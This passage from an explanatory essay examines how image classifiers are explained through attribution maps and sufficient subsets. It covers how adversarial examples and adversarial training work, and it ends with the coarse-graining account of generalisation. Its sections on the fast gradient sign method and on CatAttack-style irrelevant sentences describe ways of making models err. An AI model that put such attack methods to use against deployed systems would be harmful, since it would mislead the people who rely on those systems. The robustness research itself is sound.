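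The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline always scores zero, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. With a black baseline, the pure black patches of a black and white cat score zero even if the network relies on them heavily.

### Parts of an image that settle the label

An explanation can name a *sufficient subset* of the features instead of scoring them all. Fixing the features in this subset keeps the output the same, whatever values the others take. Suppose the saturated network answers "yes" when its output is above 0.5, and neither feature can be negative. Fixing $x_1$ at 2 then guarantees a "yes" for any value of $x_2$. Unlike a map, this explanation includes an explicit claim about the feature left out.

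Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out a causal definition of this kind, which Halpern had developed earlier for explanations in general. The variables are the pixels and the label. They assume, as earlier work on image classifiers did, that no pixel influences another. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of images under consideration. A group of pixels, with the values they have in the image, explains the label relative to $\mathcal{K}$ if it meets three main conditions:

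1. Sufficiency. If we take any image in $\mathcal{K}$ and give these pixels these values, the classifier returns the same label.
2. Necessity. In every image in $\mathcal{K}$ that already has these pixel values and this label, at least one pixel of the group belongs to a minimal set of pixels that we could change to get a different label.
3. Minimality. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

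The minimal set in the second condition may include pixels from outside the group. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 if any of three pixels is on, and the first and third are on. Turning off the first alone doesn't change the label, but turning off both does. Each of these two pixels therefore explains the label by itself.

Chockler and Halpern point out that a photograph's label usually has several explanations too. The ears and nose can be enough for a classifier to label a picture "cat", but so can the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. An explanation that includes only the ears and nose may therefore omit other features to which the classifier responds just as strongly.

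The number of pixels an explanation needs depends on $\mathcal{K}$. For example, the earlier classifier A labels a four-pixel image "bright" if the mean pixel value exceeds 0.5. Suppose all four pixels are 0.6.

| Images in $\mathcal{K}$ | Pixels needed to explain "bright" |
| --- | --- |
| All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 | All four |
| Those with every pixel at 0.3 or above | Any three |
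| Those with every pixel at 0.45 or above | Any two |

Every row uses the same classifier and image. In the last row, the two omitted pixels make no difference to the label, but only as long as neither falls below 0.45.

According to Chockler and Halpern, the explanations that most existing tools produce fit the definition if $\mathcal{K}$ contains the original image and every partly covered version of it. If an explanation then consists of the cat's ears and nose, we can infer that covering the rest of the cat wouldn't change the label, but not what would happen if we replaced the rest with a dog's body.

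The exact conditions often fail in practice, so Chockler and Halpern also define *partial* explanations, each with a goodness $(\alpha, \beta)$. Here $\beta$ is a lower bound on the probability that fixing the pixels produces the label, and $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the probability that the necessity condition holds among images that already have these pixel values and the label.

High values can still be misleading. Brain tumours are rare, so a classifier returns "no tumor" for nearly every scan of a typical population. Any single pixel can then count as a good partial explanation, because the classifier almost always gives that answer when the pixel is fixed. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely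 tumour sites. The definition stays the same, but someone has to choose the range of images to suit the question.

### Why the rest makes no difference

A sufficient subset establishes something like Woodward's conditional irrelevance, but only within $\mathcal{K}$ and only for the values that the chosen pixels have in one image. An explanation should also include a reason for leaving details out, and neither a sufficient subset nor a map provides one.

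A pixel can have a zero gradient for several reasons. All the weights leading from it may be zero, in which case it never affects the output. Like $x_1$ above, it may feed a saturated unit, and then it matters once its value falls far enough. Or it may feed a ReLU unit that is switched off, and then it matters once other pixels switch that unit on. The map leaves the pixel blank in all three cases, even though the network will behave differently in each case on other photographs. Batterman and Woodward appeal to the statistics of photographs, which could supply a further kind of reason, but a map of one image doesn't contain those statistics either.

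Maps and sufficient subsets are also poorly suited to coarse-graining, because they pick out individual pixels, whereas coarse-graining keeps combinations of pixels. Classifier A is a perfect coarse-grainer, since it uses only the mean. Its gradient map has the value 0.25 everywhere, so no pixel looks irrelevant. If sufficiency is judged over all images, the only sufficient subset of a uniformly 0.6 image is the whole image, which doesn't show that only the mean matters. We could infer this from the equal gradients of such a simple classifier, but a deep network's gradients describe it only near one image.

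The opposite mistake is also possible. If a map highlights a cat's outline, the network may be using the shape of the outline or the texture of the fur at the edge.

### Was a map ever meant to explain this?

A defender of attribution maps can reply that these demands are unfair. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. An attribution map uses a trained network to explain one output. A theory of generalisation might use the network and its training procedure to explain the whole function it computes. Someone who asks why the network labelled one photograph "cat" isn't asking why it does well on others.

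This is a good defence of maps, but it also means that accurate maps do little to support the coarse-graining explanation, which is about the whole function. The defence also answers only part of the demand, because saying that the background made no difference to this label is a claim about other images with the same cat and different backgrounds. Even a local explanation therefore has to specify which backgrounds it covers.

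Philosophers also disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that they are mathematical. Running a network on a chip is a causal process, but we want to understand the function, which is the same on every chip that works properly. The output depends on the input roughly as a sum depends on the numbers we add. Buijsman thinks we can still ask what the output would have been for a different input, and that changing the input meets all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention except the requirement that the relation be causal.

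This leaves a problem about direction. We explain outputs by inputs and not the other way round, but mathematical dependence often runs both ways. For instance, some methods start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman answers that any computer running the network has to process the input before producing the output.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies Woodward's account of causation to methods that list the smallest changes to an input that would alter a decision. In his example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant with an income of 60,000, savings of 20,000 and a debt of 200,000. The model would have approved her if either her income or her savings had been 4,000 higher. Baron concludes that such lists give causal information but may leave some of it out, so the applicant can't infer that her debt played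 no part just because it isn't listed.

Grimsley is more pessimistic in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that deep networks are too complex for anyone to state the relevant causal relations between their parts, and that many non-causal accounts of explanation also fail.

Buijsman and Baron both rely on what would happen if the input were different, so the choice between "causal" and "mathematical" matters less than it may seem for the question of omitted details. But the mathematical view suggests that a good reason might be a proof that covers every input, like the argument from classifier A's formula. Buijsman suggests that mathematical constraints could similarly explain generalisation. His example is the information bottleneck, though the evidence for it is disputed.

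### Maps of networks with random weights

So far we have assumed that a map at least describes the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution map.)

Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 93.9 per cent of the test images. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity. They did the same with smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

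| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's features, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two methods | Almost no change |
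| Integrated gradients | As above | Signs change, but the picture still looks similar |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, to more than 95 per cent accuracy on those labels. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on random labels.

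The result for integrated gradients arises because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. When the baseline is black and the image shows a digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit remains visible even if the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. This makes it harder to use maps as evidence of coarse-graining. If a network had discarded the cat's texture, we would expect a map to highlight only the outline, but some methods would also produce that map for a network with random weights.

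*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the task. It uses images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determines the label. On these images, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive evidence against a method. A method that passes produces maps that depend on the network's weights, but those maps may still be wrong.

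### Different maps for the same label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for changes to the image that were too small to see and would keep the label the same, but would alter the map as much as possible. In their printed examples, no pixel value changes by more than 8, about 3 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255.

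They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet had labelled correctly, and also trained their own network on CIFAR-10. They altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to increase the difference between its map and the original map. Of the versions that kept the original label, they selected the one whose map differed most. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third pushed the scores into a region chosen beforehand. They report that such changes can produce dramatically different maps for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

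This can happen without any error in the method. For example, let $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. At (1.00, 1.01), it is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also move all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, although the output rises by only 0.01.

So an unstable map isn't necessarily a wrong one. But it does mean that what we learn from it may not hold even for a photograph that looks identical to us. Ghorbani and colleagues chose their changes on purpose, which makes this a worst case. Researchers also use a milder test, for example in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which adds random noise to an image and measures how similar the two maps are. (Whether the outputs themselves are stable is a separate question.)

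### What recent evaluations find

The randomisation test has become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports that the maps change a great deal. Grad-CAM also passes the test in two applied papers from 2026, *AgroVisNet* (on plant diseases) and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*. In both, the maps became nearly uniform when the final layers had random weights. Each cell in the sign-language maps covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps can show that a hand mattered but are too coarse to show the boundaries of single fingers.

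Both papers also say that a map's looking plausible isn't evidence that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the network does. Their tests of faithfulness remove pixels in order of score and record how quickly the network's confidence falls, or start from a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. The results are compared with those for a random order on 200 test images.

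*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results of such tests can depend on the size of the regions removed, what replaces them, and whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. This is the problem of choosing $\mathcal{K}$ again. For example, blurring a region may make no difference even though painting it black makes a large one. The network may also lose confidence simply because it has never seen an image with holes in it, as Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted.

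The same paper cites an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features and retrained the network. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. Retraining avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on, but it measures how much information about the label a new network can still use. Redundant photographs may retain a lot of that information even if the original network relied entirely on the removed pixels.

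*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several tests of faithfulness that need not agree, including how much the prediction drops when we remove the top features, how much it drops when we keep only those features, and whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline value. Integrated gradients automatically pass the last test, even for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where they give a score of zero to a feature whose removal takes the output to zero.

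*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that a partly masked image can get the same label through a different internal computation, so it checks whether the masked image produces hidden activations similar to those of the original. The same problem affects sufficient subsets. If we cover a cat's body and the network still returns "cat", the ears and nose are enough for the label, but they may not have produced it when the whole cat was visible.

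*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions by intervening on 116 features inside a network, not on pixels. SHAP uses the averaging over orders described above. For a linear classifier, the correlation between a feature's attributed importance and the size of its measured effect was 0.256, both for SHAP and for integrated gradients. For a nonlinear classifier, it was about 0.28. The correlation with the direction of the effect was near zero in the linear case and not statistically significant in the nonlinear one. The linear classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410. A high attribution was thus a weak sign that a feature mattered, and was almost no guide to whether strengthening the feature would raise or lower the output.

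## How much do network outputs change when the input changes slightly?

A more direct way to find out whether a detail matters is to change it and see what the network does. The result depends a great deal on how we choose the change. Researchers make four kinds of measurement:

- **Random noise.** Add an independent random number to every pixel.
- **Natural corruptions.** Blur the image, add fog or snow, or compress the file heavily.
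- **Worst-case changes.** Fix a maximum size and search for the most damaging change within it. If the network then errs, the altered image is an adversarial example.
- **Harmless rewording.** Alter the layout or wording of a question to a language model, or add an irrelevant sentence, so that the right answer stays the same.

Tests with noise and corruptions measure how a network usually responds to changes in its input, while a worst-case search looks for any change within a set size limit that makes the network fail. The same network can look very stable in one test and very unstable in another.

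### The size of a change

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to an image's values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. One grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is then 1/255. The two usual measures of size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

We can measure a change to an image by the largest change to any pixel value or by the Euclidean length of the whole change. If we alter all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, the largest pixel change is 0.031 and the Euclidean length is 1.74. If we turn a single black pixel white, the largest pixel change is 1 and the length is 1.73. The lengths are almost the same, even though the first change is spread thinly over the whole picture and the second is a visible dot.

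Neither measure matches how much change people notice. Moving a striped shirt one pixel to the side in a picture can change many pixel values by a lot, although the picture looks the same.

### Why noise and the worst case differ

Suppose a classifier's score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with $d$ input values and weights that are all either $+w$ or $-w$. We move every value up or down by $e$. If each move has the same sign as its weight, every term adds $ew$, and the score shifts by

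$$\text{worst case} = e\,d\,w$$

If we choose the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. A sum of $d$ independent terms of size $ew$ has mean zero and standard deviation

$$\text{random signs} = e\,w\sqrt{d}$$

The ratio is $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, $d$ is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388. Both changes have the same largest pixel change and the same Euclidean length, so the difference comes entirely from the pattern of signs.

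For example, let $w$ be 0.001 and $e$ one grey level. The worst-case change shifts the score by 0.59, and a random one typically shifts it by 0.0015. If a shift of 0.5 alters the label, the worst-case change will alter it, while a random change would have to produce a shift more than 300 standard deviations from the mean. For noise to typically shift the score by 0.59, it would have to change each pixel by 388 grey levels, but an 8-bit image has only 256. We can therefore infer almost nothing about this classifier's worst case from its passing a noise test.

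With unequal weights the two shifts are $e\sum|w_i|$ and $e\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, and their ratio is smaller than with equal weights. If only $k$ weights are non-zero, and they are equal in size, the ratio is $\sqrt k$. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes a similar result for linear and quadratic classifiers, whose robustness to random changes exceeds their worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$.

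A classifier with many inputs can still be robust to small changes. The earlier classifier A uses the mean of the pixels, so each weight is $1/d$. Moving every pixel by $e$ shifts the mean by at most $e$, however many pixels there are. The ratio is still $\sqrt d$, but both shifts are small. The earlier linear network was fragile because its many leftover weights were large in total, so a well-chosen change could make their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

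### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that very small changes to an image can make a deep network mislabel it. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ of smallest Euclidean length such that the network labels $x+r$ as $l$ and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Finding this $r$ exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. AlexNet, an ImageNet network, labelled photographs "ostrich" after they made changes that are hard to see. The root-mean-square change per value, averaged over 64 examples, was 0.0065, which is less than two grey levels.

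They also compared worst-case changes with noise on MNIST digits. The table gives results on the training images for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and a test error of 1.64 per cent.

| Change | Typical size per pixel | Images mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 0.058 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% |

With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the linear calculation predicts that noise must be about 28 times as large as a worst-case change to shift the score as much. The results roughly match this prediction.

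Changes designed to make one network mislabel images can also mislead a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST, then took the changes they had designed for one network and enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the other half mislabelled 43 per cent of the altered images, against 2.7 per cent with Gaussian noise of the same size. The vulnerability must therefore come from the data or the training method rather than from accidents of a particular training run. Perhaps networks learn features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

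Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" close to almost every image, which random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simpler explanation that deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers. They turned this into a fast method of attack, the *fast gradient sign method*:

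$$\delta = e\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss for image $x$ with correct label $y$. This is the worst-case change from the linear calculation, with the gradient of the loss replacing the weights, and it requires only one gradient computation.

| Data | Network | $e$ | Error on altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Linear (softmax) classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% |
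| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% |

A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, so this $e$ isn't directly comparable with grey levels. A change of 0.25 is visible on MNIST, but people can still read the digits easily. The maxout network's average confidence in its answers on the altered digits was 97.6 per cent.

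Goodfellow and colleagues then included altered images in the training, a method now called *adversarial training*. The MNIST maxout network's error on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. As a control, they trained with random noise instead. The error was 86.2 per cent when the noise moved each pixel up or down by the full $e$, and 90.4 per cent when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to $e$. Training on noise gave almost no protection against worst-case changes, as we would expect if changes with random signs mostly cancel out.

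The linear explanation is incomplete. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates where these regions begin and end along a line. In its tests, an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed significantly more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, which seems right if the assumption is exact linearity. But the number of boundaries doesn't tell us how much the slope changes at each one, so the score could still rise fairly steadily along the line, which is all that the $\sqrt d$ argument needs.

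### A guarantee from the margin

Failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. For a proof, we need a bound on how fast the scores can change. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label, and suppose that for any two images

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The smallest such $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the score difference. A change $\delta$ can lower $g$ by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the predicted label stays ahead of this rival as long as

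$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g(x)}{L}$$

The *margin* is the smallest value of $g(x)$ over all rivals. If $L$ holds for every rival, no change shorter than margin/$L$ can alter the label. For example, if the margin is 2 and $L=4$, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label. The value of $L$ depends on how we measure length. For the linear score with equal-sized weights, $L$ is $dw$ if we measure length by the largest pixel change and $w\sqrt d$ if we use Euclidean length.

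In a deep network we can bound $L$ by multiplying the bounds of the layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers, leaving out its normalisation steps. Their product is about 790,000. The difference between two scores can change at most $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the whole list of scores, so a photograph with a margin of 10 is guaranteed to keep its label under changes of Euclidean length up to 0.000009. Changing one colour value by one grey level is a change over 400 times larger, so the guarantee is useless. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. The layers may never all amplify the same change at once, so $L$ may be smaller than the product.

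One remedy is to design or train a network so that its bound stays small. Bastounis and colleagues mention Parseval networks, in which each layer's constant is below 1, and *LipShiFT* (2025) applies a similar idea to a vision transformer. But a small bound also limits the margins. If the network correctly labels two images of different classes that are a distance $D$ apart, their margins can add up to at most $LD$. The guarantees also cover only fairly small changes. *LipShiFT* was tested for changes of Euclidean length 36/255, which is about two thirds of a grey level per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph.

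### Current results for images

Most research on robustness relies on adversarial training, without a proof. The usual objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, an inner search takes several gradient steps to look for the change that increases the loss most, cutting back any pixel change that exceeds $\epsilon$. The network then trains on the altered image. Training with this search takes far more computation.

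*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two follow gradients, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one only queries the network's outputs. The *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under all of them, while the *clean accuracy* is its ordinary test accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 robust networks on the leaderboard in July 2026. The most robust in each category were:

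| Data | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four date from 2024, as do the newest networks on the leaderboard. (CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.) An imperceptible or barely perceptible change can therefore make the best network on ImageNet mislabel about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise label correctly.

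These figures are probably a little too high, because a stronger attack can only lower them. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists the same ImageNet network with the same clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 58.92 per cent. Sources also disagree about which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. Another ImageNet network, a Swin-L transformer, scored 79.7 per cent on clean images and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). That test used a random sample of 1,000 photographs, so a difference of one or two percentage points from the table means little.

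Networks without adversarial training do much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack brings nearly all of them below 10 per cent. Yet their test scores can be excellent, reaching 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 91 per cent on ImageNet in Bunzel's comparison.

Robust networks are also less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, at the limits of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. For many of the CIFAR designs, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related design instead, but the ImageNet networks were matched directly. The gap has been narrowing, as the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those from 2024.

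Scaling up improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks with up to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted curves to the results that level off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. They estimate that, even with unlimited data of perfect quality, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

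### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Corruption benchmarks use a fixed list of disturbances instead of searching for them. The most common, ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and changes of contrast. Many of them alter pixels by far more than 4/255, but they are not tailored to a particular network.

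People used to be clearly better than networks at recognising distorted images. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The best networks matched or beat the people on most sets, though the people saw each image only briefly. The networks and the people still got different images wrong, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that both rely on the same features.

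### When people are fooled too

The standard worst-case test assumes that a change within the limit never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered images and later the originals, and were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered ones. Some altered images no longer showed any clear object, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal.

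Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted them. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. If the people would have correctly labelled every image that the network did, their average accuracy on all 10,000 altered images would be 90.46 per cent, close to the level where the fitted curves flatten out.

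The study had only three participants, all of whom knew the research. It also doesn't measure worst-case human performance, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so the comparison favours people.

Still, it shows that a limit of 8/255 on such tiny pictures allows some changes that affect the correct label. We shouldn't count a network's response to those as an error. This problem arises mainly with networks that are already robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images designed to fool ordinary networks misled people only when people had little time to look. Images designed to fool robust networks misled them more easily, so robust networks seem to rely more on features that people also use. The overlap is only partial, though. As the title of *Adversarial robustness does not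 entail human-aligned categorization* states, a robust network doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do.

### Rewording a question

Text has no equivalent of a small pixel change, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers therefore choose changes that shouldn't affect the right answer and measure how much a language model's accuracy varies.

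The layout of a prompt alone can affect a language model's accuracy. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a question and its answer. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy was 76 percentage points higher with the best format they tried than with the worst. This gap is closer to a worst-case result than to an average.

Irrelevant information can also change a model's output. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five smaller ones. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

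A 2025 study called CatAttack searched for irrelevant sentences that cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. One of them, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers found the sentences with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, but the sentences also caused errors in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, much as adversarial images for one network often fool another. Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, so the numbers don't describe current systems. But they show that a model can have high accuracy on one wording of a test and still make large errors on another.

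### Is instability unavoidable?

Some theorists have tried to prove that accurate classifiers of high-dimensional inputs must be unstable. Bastounis and colleagues begin their account with random points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate $x_1$ is positive and to class B if it is negative. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an average of $1/d$. A standard inequality then gives

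$$P\big(|x_1| \ge d^{-1/4}\big) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For $d = 150{,}528$, at least 99.7 per cent of the points have a first coordinate within 0.051 of zero, while two random points are usually about 1.4 apart. Almost every point is therefore close to the boundary between the classes, so a small change can move it across.

But here the change alters the correct class, so a perfect classifier should change its answer, as it should for the horse that has come to look like another animal. This case doesn't explain why a network mislabels a photograph that still looks exactly the same.

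Other results concern how close inputs lie to misclassified ones. Suppose that all the points on the sphere belong to one class and a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them. Among regions covering 1 per cent of the surface, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. In high dimensions, half of all points lie within about $2.3/\sqrt d$ of the cap, which is 0.042 for $d=3{,}072$, so at least half lie that close to the errors whatever shape the mislabelled region has. If the classifier mislabels only one point in a million, the distance rises to 0.086. Even a tiny error rate therefore puts a mistake close to most inputs, provided the inputs are spread over the whole sphere.

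Photographs aren't spread out like this, because most of their variance lies along relatively few patterns of pixels. The argument therefore applies to photographs only if they are still spread out enough in the directions that matter, which is hard to check. The other theorems in the survey have assumptions of their own:

| Classifier | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | Each class spread widely enough through the input space | Most inputs are close to one with a different label |
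| Any | Inputs computed by a smooth function from Gaussian random numbers | Sensitivity increases with the number of dimensions |
| ReLU network with random weights | Any given input | A small damaging change probably exists |
| Any | A specially built distribution | High accuracy requires vulnerability |
| Networks of one given size | A specially built distribution with well-separated classes | Every accurate network of that size is vulnerable, but a larger one can be accurate and stable |

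The last row shows that vulnerability can be unavoidable for small networks but avoidable for larger ones. The survey also describes a case in which two perfectly accurate networks can have arbitrarily similar weights, yet one is stable and the other unstable. We can't tell from a test score which kind we have. Theorists continue to extend results about vulnerability to more realistic designs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes its claim about networks that apply small filters across an image. But a result about most networks of some design may not hold for the ones that training finds.

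Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke connected stability with the number of weights in 2021. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ weights are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. The second estimate holds if the inputs are spread out roughly as the sphere argument requires, the labels contain noise, and the weights are not too large and affect the output smoothly. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. With the 1.65 million weights of the small Inception, the right-hand side is about 10 for inputs scaled to length 1.

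This law may help to explain why larger networks are often more robust, but it doesn't make instability unavoidable. It only sets a minimum for $L$, so a network with enough weights may or may not be smooth. A large $L$ also means only that the output changes quickly near some inputs, which may be far from any photograph. The law is about networks that fit noise, so it clearly applies to Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on random labels, but less clearly to networks trained on photographs whose labels are nearly all correct.

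People are perhaps the best evidence that much of the instability is avoidable. The changes that cause ordinary networks to misclassify photographs usually make no difference to us, so there must be some way to classify the altered photographs correctly, even if no artificial network has matched human performance.

Bastounis and colleagues suggest a more general reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and stability: a network loses information when it turns very many numbers into a simple prediction. But losing information doesn't in itself make a classifier unstable. Classifier A keeps only an image's mean, yet small pixel changes barely affect its score.

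## Can a coarse-graining explanation survive unstable outputs?

Adversarial examples seem to count directly against the coarse-graining explanation. If a network ignores the fine detail of a photograph, slight changes to the pixels shouldn't turn a cat into a truck. The objection has four steps:

1. The coarse-graining explanation claims that networks generalise because they discard small-scale detail.
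2. If a network has discarded some detail, changes confined to that detail can't alter its output.
3. Adversarial changes are confined to small-scale detail.
4. Some adversarial changes alter the output.

It follows that the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. Step 4 is a measured fact, even for networks trained to resist such changes, so a defender has to reject one of the other steps. Those who point to the stability of networks under noise reject step 2, because a network may ignore almost every change to a detail without ignoring all of them. The physicist Richard Kenway rejects step 3, because a tiny change can contain a trace of something that the network amplifies. A third group rejects step 1 as stated, because they think a network discards different detail from what people would discard.

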